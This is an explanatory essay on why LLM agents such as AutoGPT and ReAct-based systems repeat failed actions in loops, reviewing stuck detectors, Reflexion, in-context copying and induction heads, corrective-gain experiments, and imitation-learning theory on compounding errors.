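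A stuck detector automates the job of noticing. OpenHands, the coding agent formerly called OpenDevin, has one that is on by default and can halt the run. As OpenHands documents it, the detector looks for:

- the same action with the same observation, four times;
- the same action leading to an error, three times;
- three messages in a row from the agent with no progress between them;
- two actions that keep alternating, with the same observations;
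- repeated errors because the history is too long for the model.

The last of these is a loop in the scaffold, which repeatedly fails to shorten the history. To detect alternating actions, a published copy of OpenHands' code checks whether the last six steps are three repeats of the same pair.

These rules would have missed GPT-3.5-turbo's search for the soap. Its cycle was four actions long, and the three identical actions at the end returned descriptions of a cabinet instead of errors. The detector also compares the reasoning attached to each action, so it may miss an agent that repeats a command but words its reasoning differently. Stricter matching avoids halting agents that are making progress, but it lets some loops run. When the detector catches a loop, it saves time and money, but the task is still unfinished.

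### Remedies that change the next action

*Focused ReAct* combines a loop detector with a change to the prompt. Li, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Focused ReAct*, restated the original question at the start of every reasoning step, so that a growing history would not bury it. When the agent repeated an action, the scaffold told the model to stop searching and answer from what it had. They tested three small models on 150 questions from HotpotQA:

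| Model | Accuracy: ReAct | Accuracy: Focused ReAct | Seconds per question: ReAct | Seconds per question: Focused ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 12.6% | 11.68 | 7.68 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 22.0% | 26.0% | 23.23 | 22.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 23.3% | 24.10 | 23.12 |

Li and colleagues report gains of 18% to 530%. The 530% gain is for Gemma, which went from three correct answers to 19. Phi answered six more questions correctly, which could easily be chance. The gains for Gemma and Llama look real, but Li and colleagues didn't test the restated question and the early stop separately, so the experiment can't show which change produced them. They also didn't report how many runs contained a loop before or after the changes.

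The early stop relies on an agent having enough information by the time it repeats itself. This was true in the paper's example, where the agent had already searched for Marktown, the Indiana community that was the answer, and was about to search for it again. Telling a model to answer can work well for questions like this, where even a partial search may have turned up the answer. It would not have helped the agent in the bathroom, which needed to go to another cabinet.

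*Reflexion* is a better test of whether a scaffold can improve the model's choices, because Shinn and colleagues compared two agents with the same loop detector. Both used GPT-3 with ReAct prompts on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The detector triggered if an agent took the same action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. For the baseline agent, the scaffold then reset the environment and started again. For the Reflexion agent, the scaffold first prompted the model to read the failed run and write a short account of its mistake, then added this account to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping at most the last three.

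Over 12 rounds of attempts, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks. The baseline stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round and finished about 22 percentage points behind. The baseline also ended loops and started over, so the difference came from the reflections, which were written by the same model that had failed. In the desk lamp run, the model wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight there, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

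This result strongly supports the scaffold view, since a change of prompt brought out an ability that the model already had. It is limited as evidence about loops because the detector also triggered on long runs without any repetition, and Shinn and colleagues didn't report how many of the rescued tasks had been loops. The method also required resetting the environment. AutoGPT worked on live websites and real files, where some actions, such as posting a tweet, can't be undone. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adapts the method to work without a reset. After every action, a second model checks the run for problems such as repeated actions that lead to the same error. If it finds one, another call writes a new plan, which the scaffold adds to the prompt for the rest of the run.

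Reflection did not help on every task or with every model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They suggest that shopping required more varied searches than the agent would try. With starchat-beta, a weaker open model, accuracy on Python problems was 26% with or without reflection. They concluded that this kind of self-correction appears only in stronger models.

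### The same scaffold with a different model

This dependence leads to the main objection, which is that changing the model often made a large difference. If the scaffold caused the loops, it should have made little. In AgentBench's household tasks, GPT-4 succeeded almost five times as often as GPT-3.5-turbo with the same scaffold. Some companies now switch models to stop loops. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through one interface, offers a loop detector that can pass the next turn to a stronger model and then switch back to the cheaper one. The detector leaves the scaffold unchanged, apart from adding a message telling the model that it is in a loop.

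A defender of the scaffold view can reply that the two causes interact. A vague error message may cause trouble only for a model that can't infer what went wrong, in which case either a better model or a clearer message would fix the problem. Some results in *Reflexion* fit this reply well. With ReAct prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4 answered 39% correctly and GPT-3.5-turbo 26%. Adding reflection raised GPT-3.5-turbo to 38%, almost matching GPT-4 without it. The comparison favors reflection, however, because the scaffold told the agent whether each answer was right and let it try again. GPT-4 also gained 12 points from reflection, rising to 51%, so the gap between the models remained 13 points.

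The reply works best for AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Their scaffolds left out information that any model would have needed, and a user in April 2023 could edit the scaffold but not the model. The reply works less well for the short runs in *ReAct* and for the search for the soap, where the prompt apparently still held the full history.

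## The view that language models copy what is already in their context

A second explanation addresses the runs in which the model repeated itself even though its prompt apparently held the full history. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompt, and an action history consists largely of the model's own earlier actions. If recording an action makes the model more likely to repeat it, a complete history could contribute to loops instead of preventing them.

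### Repetition in ordinary text

Researchers had studied this tendency before AutoGPT existed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages under greedy decoding. After a passage about a lunar crater, the model wrote one new sentence and then repeated another, about the crater's location, until the output ended. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the training articles repeated the one before, so the model had hardly any examples of repetition to learn from.

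To find the cause, Xu and colleagues put repeated sentences into the prompt. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. This held for sentences from Wikipedia and books, and even for strings of random words. Each further copy raised the probability again, until it levelled off. The effect was stronger for sentences that had a high probability from the start. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model's own output is especially likely to set off a loop.

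*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a mechanism that would have this effect. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two heads in different layers can work as a pair. The first records, at each token's position, which token came before it. When the model reaches some token A, the second head, called an induction head, finds an earlier token B that was preceded by A and raises the probability that B comes next. The pair therefore completes "A B ... A" with B, whatever A and B are.

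Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models, and the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models, they had only correlations, such as the heads forming at the same point in training as that ability. Later work extended the direct evidence somewhat. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance once their induction heads were switched off. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle.

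Agents need to copy from their context to pick up the format of a *ReAct* prompt from a few worked examples, or to reproduce a file name exactly as it appeared in an observation. But copying could also explain why GPT-3.5-turbo repeated itself while searching for the soap. By action 6, the history contained "open cabinet 1" followed by "close cabinet 1", and the model had just written "open cabinet 1" again. It then wrote "close cabinet 1" and the rest of the same four-action cycle. AutoGPT's similarity search may have made repetition worse by giving an agent that had started to repeat itself extra copies of the repeated step. Both cases fit the copying view, but nobody has published an analysis of GPT-3.5-turbo's internals that would confirm it.

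An agent's history also differs from "I love oranges" because it includes an error message when an action fails, which gives the model a reason not to repeat that action. Anyone who holds the copying view has to show that the repeated text affects the model more strongly than the error message does.

### Measuring what a failure record does

In August 2026, Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* tested this on six small models trained to follow instructions. The models had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and came from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families.

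Most of the tests took place in ToolShed, a simulated office with 12 tools for handling files, contacts, calendars and messages. Each test item is a run stopped just before a call that will fail. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, for example by writing `find_contacts` instead of `find_contact`, or "September 19, 2026" where the tool required 2026-09-19, so every model faced the same mistakes. A second set of items used short Python programs, each with one deliberate error, and the interpreter's real error output.

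The models did not write anything at this stage. Gumaan gave each one a prompt and computed the probability that it would write the failed call, token for token. The scaffold's usual record of a failure consists of the call and its error message, so the comparison is between the prompt without that record and the prompt with it. The difference is the corrective gain, G:

```
G = log p(failed call | prompt before the attempt)
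  - log p(failed call | prompt with the call and its error)
```

The logarithms are natural, so G is measured in nats. A change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. A positive G means the record made a repeat of the failed call less probable, as its designers intended, and a negative G means it made a repeat more probable.

A negative gain could have two causes. The model might misread the error message, or the mere presence of the call in the prompt might outweigh the message. To separate them, Gumaan added a third prompt in which the call received a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", with no indication of success or failure. This gives two differences:

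```
copying term = log p(failed call | prompt with call and neutral reply)
             - log p(failed call | prompt before the attempt)

meaning term = log p(failed call | prompt with call and error)
             - log p(failed call | prompt with call and neutral reply)
```

When the two terms are added, the neutral prompt cancels out, leaving the probability after the failure minus the probability before it. That is the corrective gain with its sign reversed:

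```
copying term + meaning term = -G
```

For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, the copying term was 11.67 nats and the meaning term 2.24. They add up to 13.91, so the corrective gain was -13.91. Having the call in the prompt made it about 117,000 times as probable, and the error message multiplied that by about nine, for a total factor of about 1.1 million. The factor can be this large because the exact wording of a call about 20 tokens long has a tiny probability to begin with. Since no probability can exceed 1, a typical failed call must have started below one in a million. The average increase per token is 0.71 nats, which roughly doubles a token's probability.

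The positive meaning term is surprising because the error message should have made it negative. Gumaan suggests that the term is positive because the message mentions the tool and the argument again, which gives the model more of the same text to copy.

The corrective gain was negative for all six models, and for each model it was negative on at least 90% of the items. It averaged -17.38 nats per call, or -1.03 nats per token, which is a factor of 2.8 per token. The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. The three models that Gumaan tested on Python programs also had a gain of about -1 nat per token, although the error output did help slightly there. For SmolLM2-360M, the meaning term was -0.67, but the copying term was 71.02.

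Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, the models would have written the failed call on none of the items before the attempt and on an average of 19% after it. The rate after the attempt was 43%, 41% and 27% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. In the last two models, the record made the failed call far more probable but never the most probable, so a strongly negative gain need not produce a loop.

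The failed call becomes more probable mostly because that particular call is in the prompt, rather than because the prompt makes all similar text more probable. The correct call, which often differs from the failed one by a single argument, also became more probable, but by 4.30 nats on average, far less than the failed call. On two of the models, Gumaan also replaced the failed call in the record with a different wrong call, and this made the original call 13.71 nats less probable.

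### Changing the record of a failure

If the text of the failed call is what causes the model to repeat it, rewriting the error message should make little difference. Gumaan tried shortening the message to a bare category name and, separately, adding a hint about the correct argument. Neither change had an effect distinguishable from zero. But repeated failures of the same call did make it more probable, by 3.33 nats after two failures and 4.03 after three, compared with one failure. The increase was already levelling off by the third failure, as it had for Xu and colleagues.

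Replacing the call with a description worked much better, removing 76% of the effect. The scaffold left out the call and wrote a note such as "attempt 1 failed: find_contact", with a short explanation that an argument name was not recognised. Greedy repeats fell to zero in five models and to 2% in the sixth. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well in the two models Gumaan tried it on, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the explanation.

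An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by only 0.07 nats, in the wrong direction and within the margin of error. Gumaan relates this to earlier findings that naming a forbidden thing makes a model more likely to mention it, but the instruction didn't name any particular call. The instruction may have added nothing to the error message, which already marked the call as a failure.

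Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 ToolShed tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps. This experiment added two remedies. One deleted the failed attempt from the prompt before the model retried. The other, a decoder ban, left the prompt unchanged but prevented the model from writing a call that had already failed. The ban blocks only the last token of such a call, and only when everything before it matches, so the model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way. A stuck detector, by comparison, acts only after the model has repeated itself.

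In the table, a run "ended in a loop" if it used up its six steps and repeated an action. The last column shows the share of failed actions that exactly matched an earlier failed action in the same run.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Runs that ended in a loop | Failed actions that were repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 42% | 29% | 31% |
| Standard record and "do not repeat" | 58% | 17% | 24% |
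| Description instead of the call | 33% | 8% | 16% |
| Standard record and decoder ban | 42% | 12% | 8% |
| Description and decoder ban | 33% | 4% | 7% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 67% | 80% |

The ban and the description both reduced loops, but neither helped the model solve more tasks. In one task, the model had to convert a distance and save the answer to a file. It wrote a call that the scaffold couldn't parse, then repeated it until the run ended. Under the ban, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Many failures at this size were unrelated to repetition, since 18% of the model's actions were sentences where the scaffold needed a call. The instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but its effect on repeats was too small to distinguish from chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the improvement.

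Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option. It restores the prompt that led to the mistake, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. Gumaan points out that random sampling would weaken this effect. The result still fits poorly with the copying view, because these runs looped most when the prompt contained no failed call to copy. *DeLoop* reports that removing a call from the record also made a larger model, Qwen3-8B, much more likely to repeat it. In the file-saving task, when a description replaced the failed call, the model still wrote the same faulty call five times, apparently arriving at it afresh from the same request and list of tools.

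The standard record reduced repeats from 80% under deletion to 31%, even though the first experiment found that such a record makes a failed call more probable. The two experiments involved different mistakes. In the first, Gumaan supplied calls that none of the models would have written under greedy decoding, whereas in the second, each failed call was the model's own first choice. A call that already has a probability of 50% can gain at most 0.69 nats, so an increase of 17 nats is impossible. Gumaan did not measure the corrective gain for mistakes the models made themselves, which are the ones that matter in a real loop. The first experiment is therefore strong evidence that copying exists in small models and can outweigh an error message, but weaker evidence that copying causes most of their loops.

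### Wrong observations, fewer loops

If accurate error messages do little to prevent repetition, inaccurate ones might not do much harm. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Oussama Zenkri and Oliver Brock found that an agent even did better when some of its observations were false.

The Lockbox, their mechanical puzzle, has four moving parts, and whether one can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to work out these dependencies by trying moves. In a simulation, GPT-4o received a text description of the puzzle after every move. The scaffold had a set probability of reporting the opposite of what the move had done. Zenkri and Brock ran 30 trials at each of seven probabilities, from 0% to 60%.

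With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. With 40% of the reports reversed, it solved the puzzle in roughly two thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as many. The share of trials with a repeated sequence of three or more actions was also lowest at that level of reversal, around 26% below the roughly 80% seen with accurate reports. With still more false reports, the agent succeeded less often and loops became more common.

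Zenkri and Brock's explanation fits the copying view. When a part doesn't move, the agent receives the same description of the puzzle again. The end of the prompt then matches an earlier point in the history, and the agent continues the pattern by repeating the same action. A false report breaks the match. But false reports could also have helped simply by making the agent change course at random, which can free it from a bad strategy whether or not the strategy came from copying. Zenkri and Brock present loops as a candidate explanation, and they did not test whether reducing loops in some other way would also raise the success rate.

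A robot arm controlled by OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, inspired the simulation. o1 solved the physical puzzle in eight of ten trials whether it received camera images, images with depth information, or an exact text description. It had solved all eight by step 11 with the plain images and by step 15 with the text, although it misjudged the result of a move 22 times with the images and six times with the text. With ten trials per condition, the difference in speed could easily be chance.

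### Copying in larger models

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were almost certainly far larger than anything Gumaan tested, so the view's relevance to AutoGPT depends on how copying changes with model size. Gumaan's results suggest that it weakens as models grow. From the smallest SmolLM2 model to the largest, the copying term fell from 21.69 to 16.08 to 11.67 nats, while the meaning term hardly changed, at 2.23, 2.54 and 2.24. The larger models copied less but didn't make better use of the error message. SmolLM2 is the only family tested at more than one size, and the pattern is less regular across families. Qwen3-0.6B had a more negative gain than the smaller SmolLM2-360M.

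A straight line through all six models, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches zero gain at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this number only to argue against using it. Leaving out one model at a time gives crossing points between 20 and 79 billion, all more than ten times the size of the largest model in the data. In larger models, copying could continue to fade or the error message could start to outweigh it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

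Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a steeper decline. Their models chose among ten buttons with different average rewards, after reading a history of random choices with the last choice repeated up to 100 more times. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, while the 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time. The larger model tended to pick the button with the best reward so far, so it was using the rewards in the history and not just how often each button appeared.

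Other experiments suggest that larger models still copy when the task is less simple. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on models with about 8 billion parameters gave unusual weight to the tokens at the same positions in their earlier replies, as if filling in a template. The researchers then let the history grow to 12 rounds, discarded all but the latest round, and let it grow again. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised the average score across eight environments from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Losing history helped these agents, whereas it had made Gumaan's agent loop. One possible reason is that Wan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so a shortened history did not commit the model to the same answer. Shorter prompts may also have helped in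 ways unrelated to copying, and the scores don't measure how many runs looped.

The best evidence on the strongest commercial models comes from question answering. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by placing wrong answers in the conversation as if the model had given them earlier, then asking the question again. Accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 37%. They also tested seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions with four options. After five planted repeats of a wrong answer, between 65% and 94% of the models' wrong answers matched it, compared with the third expected if they had guessed among the three wrong options.

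Strong models differed widely in how much they copied. Nam and colleagues asked for 50 replies to each open-ended question. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally gave about 49 different replies per question, but only eight when one of its replies already appeared five times in its context. GPT-4.1's count fell from 48 to 46. None of these tests included an error message, so they correspond to Gumaan's copying term and do not measure the meaning term. The models may also have treated the lack of any challenge to an answer as a sign that it was right.

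A model can also pick up a pattern of mistakes without repeating any particular one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total, adding a number from a list at each turn. They edited the history to make a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong. With a correct history, open models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They made new mistakes more often as the share of wrong totals grew, although the correct step at each turn did not depend on the earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded these models for completing tasks, which could have weakened their tendency to continue the text, or because the prompt left out their earlier reasoning,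 so each turn started afresh.

Nobody has yet measured the corrective gain of a large model acting as an agent. The measurement would take only a few hundred passes through each model, with no text to generate. It requires the probability of a chosen call under a chosen prompt, which anyone can compute for a model with open weights but which companies don't usually provide for their own models. The failed calls should include the model's own mistakes, since a large model may give Gumaan's damaged calls almost no probability at any stage. If a model reasons before making a call, the call's probability depends on that reasoning, so researchers would have to sample many replies and count the repeats. They would also need full runs from several models to find out whether a more negative gain goes with a higher loop rate, and Gumaan had full runs from only one. The comparison should include models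 of the same size with and without training on multi-step runs, because a larger model may copy less because of its training rather than its size.

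## The view that chat models had never been trained on their own actions

A third explanation is that chat tuning had given the models of 2023 almost no training in working from a record of their own actions. In a chat, a person reads every reply, points out mistakes and decides when the conversation is over. In AutoGPT's continuous mode, a program returned the results, and nobody corrected the model or stopped it. After a few dozen cycles, the prompt contained a record of the model's own commands, some of which had failed, and the model had to use that record to choose a sensible next command. On this view, even a capable model in a well-built scaffold could have gone wrong.

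### What chat training contained

Published datasets give some idea of what chat models are trained on. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" and "Hold on". In five open datasets for chat tuning, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two datasets built from the output of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui's explanation is that people write polished sample replies and prefer polished replies when they rank them, so few examples show a mistake followed by its correction.

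Recorded agent runs were also scarce. According to *AgentTuning* (2023), developers had plenty of instructions and replies, but runs were much harder to collect because an agent has to navigate a complex environment to produce one. *Enhancing the General Agent Capabilities of Low-Parameter LLMs* (2024) likewise distinguishes an agent's exchanges with an environment from the general-purpose data then openly available.

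Taken literally, though, the claim that chat models had never trained on their own output is wrong, because chat tuning uses people's rankings of the model's own replies. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, count training on such rankings as retraining a model on its own output, which they recommend as a way to fix some faults of imitation. The view therefore has to be about actions. A chat reply changes nothing outside the conversation, whereas a command may change a file or return an error, and the next command should depend on which happened.

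### How small errors grow

Robotics researchers had studied a similar problem for years. In imitation learning, they record an expert at work and train a learner to predict the expert's action in each situation. The recordings cover only the situations the expert encountered, so one wrong action can put the learner in a situation where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

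Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out limits on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong), and the learner's action differs from the expert's with an average probability of ε. The learner's extra cost, compared with the expert's, is then at most:

```
T² × ε       if ε is the error rate in situations
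             the expert reaches (plain imitation)

u × T × ε    if ε is the error rate in situations
             the learner itself reaches
```

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. For a run of 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit for plain imitation is 50² × 0.01 = 25 wrong actions, or half the run. If a mistake wastes only one step, u is 1 and the second limit is 0.5.

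The figure of 25 is a worst case. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps could mean a 50% chance of a mistake at the first step and no risk after that. If that one mistake makes all 50 actions wrong, the expected number of wrong actions is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it takes about 10.9 wrong actions on average. In a sequence-prediction problem that Ross and colleagues cite, the figure would be 9.4. The last two figures are roughly 20 times the 0.5 mistakes predicted by multiplying 50 steps by 1%.

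The lower limit applies only if the learner achieves the 1% error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including those caused by its own mistakes. This is harder than achieving it in the expert's situations. Mistakes must also take few steps to undo. If one wrong command can ruin the rest of the run, for example by deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as high as 50, and the limit goes back up to 25. In the search for the soap, mistakes were usually easy to undo, since a wrong command usually wasted only a step.

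Ross and colleagues trained a learner on the situations its own actions led to. They let it act, had the expert name the right action in each situation it reached, added those examples to the training data and trained it again. They repeated this cycle and called the method DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". The equivalent for AutoGPT would have been to run the model, find each point where it had just failed, and write out the command it should have tried next.

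The theorem explains how a model that is nearly always right could still fail at long tasks, but it doesn't predict loops, because a learner in an unfamiliar situation might act at random instead of repeating itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) comes closer to explaining loops, although it studies written reasoning, not tool use. It describes a student model that was trained on a teacher model's reasoning and looped more than the teacher. In one example, the teacher corrected a faulty equation immediately, while the student derived the same contradiction two or three more times before it identified the mistake.

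### Repeating the expert's last action

Imitation can teach repetition directly if the expert's own actions tend to repeat. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a driver at a red light. The recording shows the driver braking at every moment until the light turns green and accelerating at every moment after. A learner that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, so it looks almost perfect on the recordings. In a real car, it would wait at the light forever.

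Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can tell from its input what the last action was. They trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks and measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. On every task, the imitator was easier to predict than the expert. For the humanoid robot, the network's average squared error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.693 for the expert. Imitators that were much more predictable than their experts also tended to earn less reward, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started to move. Earlier researchers had found that giving a learner more history could improve its score on recordings while making its real performance worse.

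Copycat imitation fits chat models poorly, although it resembles what happens when an agent gets stuck with its full history in the prompt. Any agent that reads its action history can tell what it did last, but a chat model would have gained little in training by predicting repeats. Xu and colleagues found that a sentence in Wikipedia almost never repeats the one before it, and people seldom send the same message twice. Copycat imitation is a bigger risk when developers fine-tune a model on recorded runs, because an agent may have good reason to scroll down a page ten times in a row.

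### Mistaking a guess for an expert's choice

A model could also go wrong by treating its own past action as evidence that someone well informed chose it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert learns where the prize is and always opens that box. A model then trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

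The model predicts well as long as the expert is playing. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right. Now the model plays the game itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random and opens box 1. Bayes' rule gives two different answers, depending on whose choice this was:

```
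P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened)

expert's choice:         1 × 1/2
                  ---------------------  =  1
                  1 × 1/2  +  0 × 1/2

random choice:         1/2 × 1/2
                  -------------------------  =  1/2
                  1/2 × 1/2  +  1/2 × 1/2
```

A model trained only to predict the expert uses the first calculation, so it predicts with certainty that it will find a prize that is there only half the time. Douglas and colleagues give an example closer to chat, in which a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. In the text the model was trained on, people who named an author usually knew who it was. Once the name is in the prompt, it therefore counts as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and the model may repeat its guess.

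One might expect a failure to correct the error, but it can make things worse. Ortega and colleagues' next example has five slot machines. One of them pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model doesn't know. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The table shows how the odds that machine 3 is the best one should change:

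| | Choice treated as the expert's | Choice treated as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before playing | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Factor for the choice | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 | 1 |
| Factor for the failure | 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Odds after playing | 1 to 2 | 1 to 12 |
| Probability | 33% | 8% |

The probability started at 20%, so in the first column the failure has made machine 3 look better. Each further failure on the same machine doubles the odds again, and after five in a row the probability is 89%.

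Ortega and colleagues simulated three sequences of 20 rounds with each calculation. When the model's choices counted as the expert's, two of the three sequences settled on a wrong machine. In one, the model played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. When its choices counted as its own, all three sequences moved to the best machine. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 rounds. Under some settings, the learner kept repeating its first random choice, so it ended up with the right machine only one time in five. It went wrong under fewer settings when the expert made more mistakes, which makes sense because a careless expert's choice is weaker evidence. Both papers calculated the choices with Bayes' rule, so they show what an ideal imitator would do, and GPT-3.5 may have behaved differently.

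The effect also depends on weak feedback. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, the factor for a failure would be 1/19, and the odds would fall to about a third of their earlier value even with the mistaken calculation. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect little harm when observations are informative. The mechanism might therefore have contributed to GPT-3.5-turbo's trouble in the bathroom, where the observations described the wrong cabinet without marking the command as invalid. It is less likely to explain why an agent retries a command after a clear error message.

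The expert must also know something that the records leave out. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned models on recorded runs of an algorithm that chose among buttons using only the rewards so far, which the models could also read. The models did about as well as the algorithm, so plain imitation can work when the expert has no hidden information.

Training on the model's own actions removes the false evidence. If the model plays the box game 100 times and then trains on those rounds, about 50 of its picks will reveal a frog, and it will learn that its own choice doesn't predict the prize. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining eliminates the fault for a simple class of tasks. They also argue that a larger model trained on more of the expert's records would still have the fault, because its predictions about the expert were already correct.

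### Measurements with a model's own errors in the context

All of this suggests that a model will do worse when its prompt contains its own mistakes. In the experiment with running totals, Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls over a long task because the prompt gets longer or because it contains more errors. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. A model with 99% accuracy on each turn would have a 50% chance of making no mistakes through turn 69. For Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without reasoning, that chance had fallen below 50% by turn 15.

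Both causes mattered. Even when the researchers corrected every earlier total, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, but larger models lost less. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and larger models were, if anything, more affected by them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing a text in the same manner, which here means making more mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped in this task, because a running total requires only the latest value, but most agents need more of their history.

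*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B as an agent in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, and in 6.7% of runs where failures took up at least 40% of the history. That comparison proves little, because hard tasks produce more failed actions and are also less likely to succeed. To control for difficulty, the researchers stopped runs partway, inserted one to three failed turns, and let the agent continue from the same state with the same number of actions left.

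Three failed turns lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points. But three neutral turns of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points, so about two thirds of the loss came from the extra text. Across all the comparisons, failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. Some of this extra loss could come from the copying that Gumaan measured, since a failed turn contains a command that the model can repeat. In runs that contained failures, deleting the last two raised the success rate by 13.6 to 20 points, although this also shortened the prompt.

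Writing code gives similar results. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models shown their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. Having the model reflect on the failure first made this less common. But at 1.5 billion parameters, having the model start over without seeing its failed program solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than reflection did. At 7 billion, the two methods tied, though reflection used 2.5 times as much output.

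These studies estimate the overall harm. Tsui tested whether a model handles an error differently when the error is its own. Tsui placed the same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the drop in accuracy between the two:

```
                   accuracy after the error in its own reply
blind spot = 1  -  ------------------------------------------
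                   accuracy after the error in the user's message
```

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that reached the right answer 60% of the time after the user's error and 21% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. The models could often recognise the error but accepted it when it appeared in their own reply. One would expect this if, as in the two-box argument, the model treats its own text as an expert's.

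The size of the blind spot is partly due to the use of planted errors. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and moved them into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The tests also had no environment to tell the model when something failed, which an agent's tools usually do.

### When a record of failure helps

A record of an error can be useful if it also shows how the agent fixed it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. The earlier recovery could have served as an example, but some types of error may also be easier to fix.

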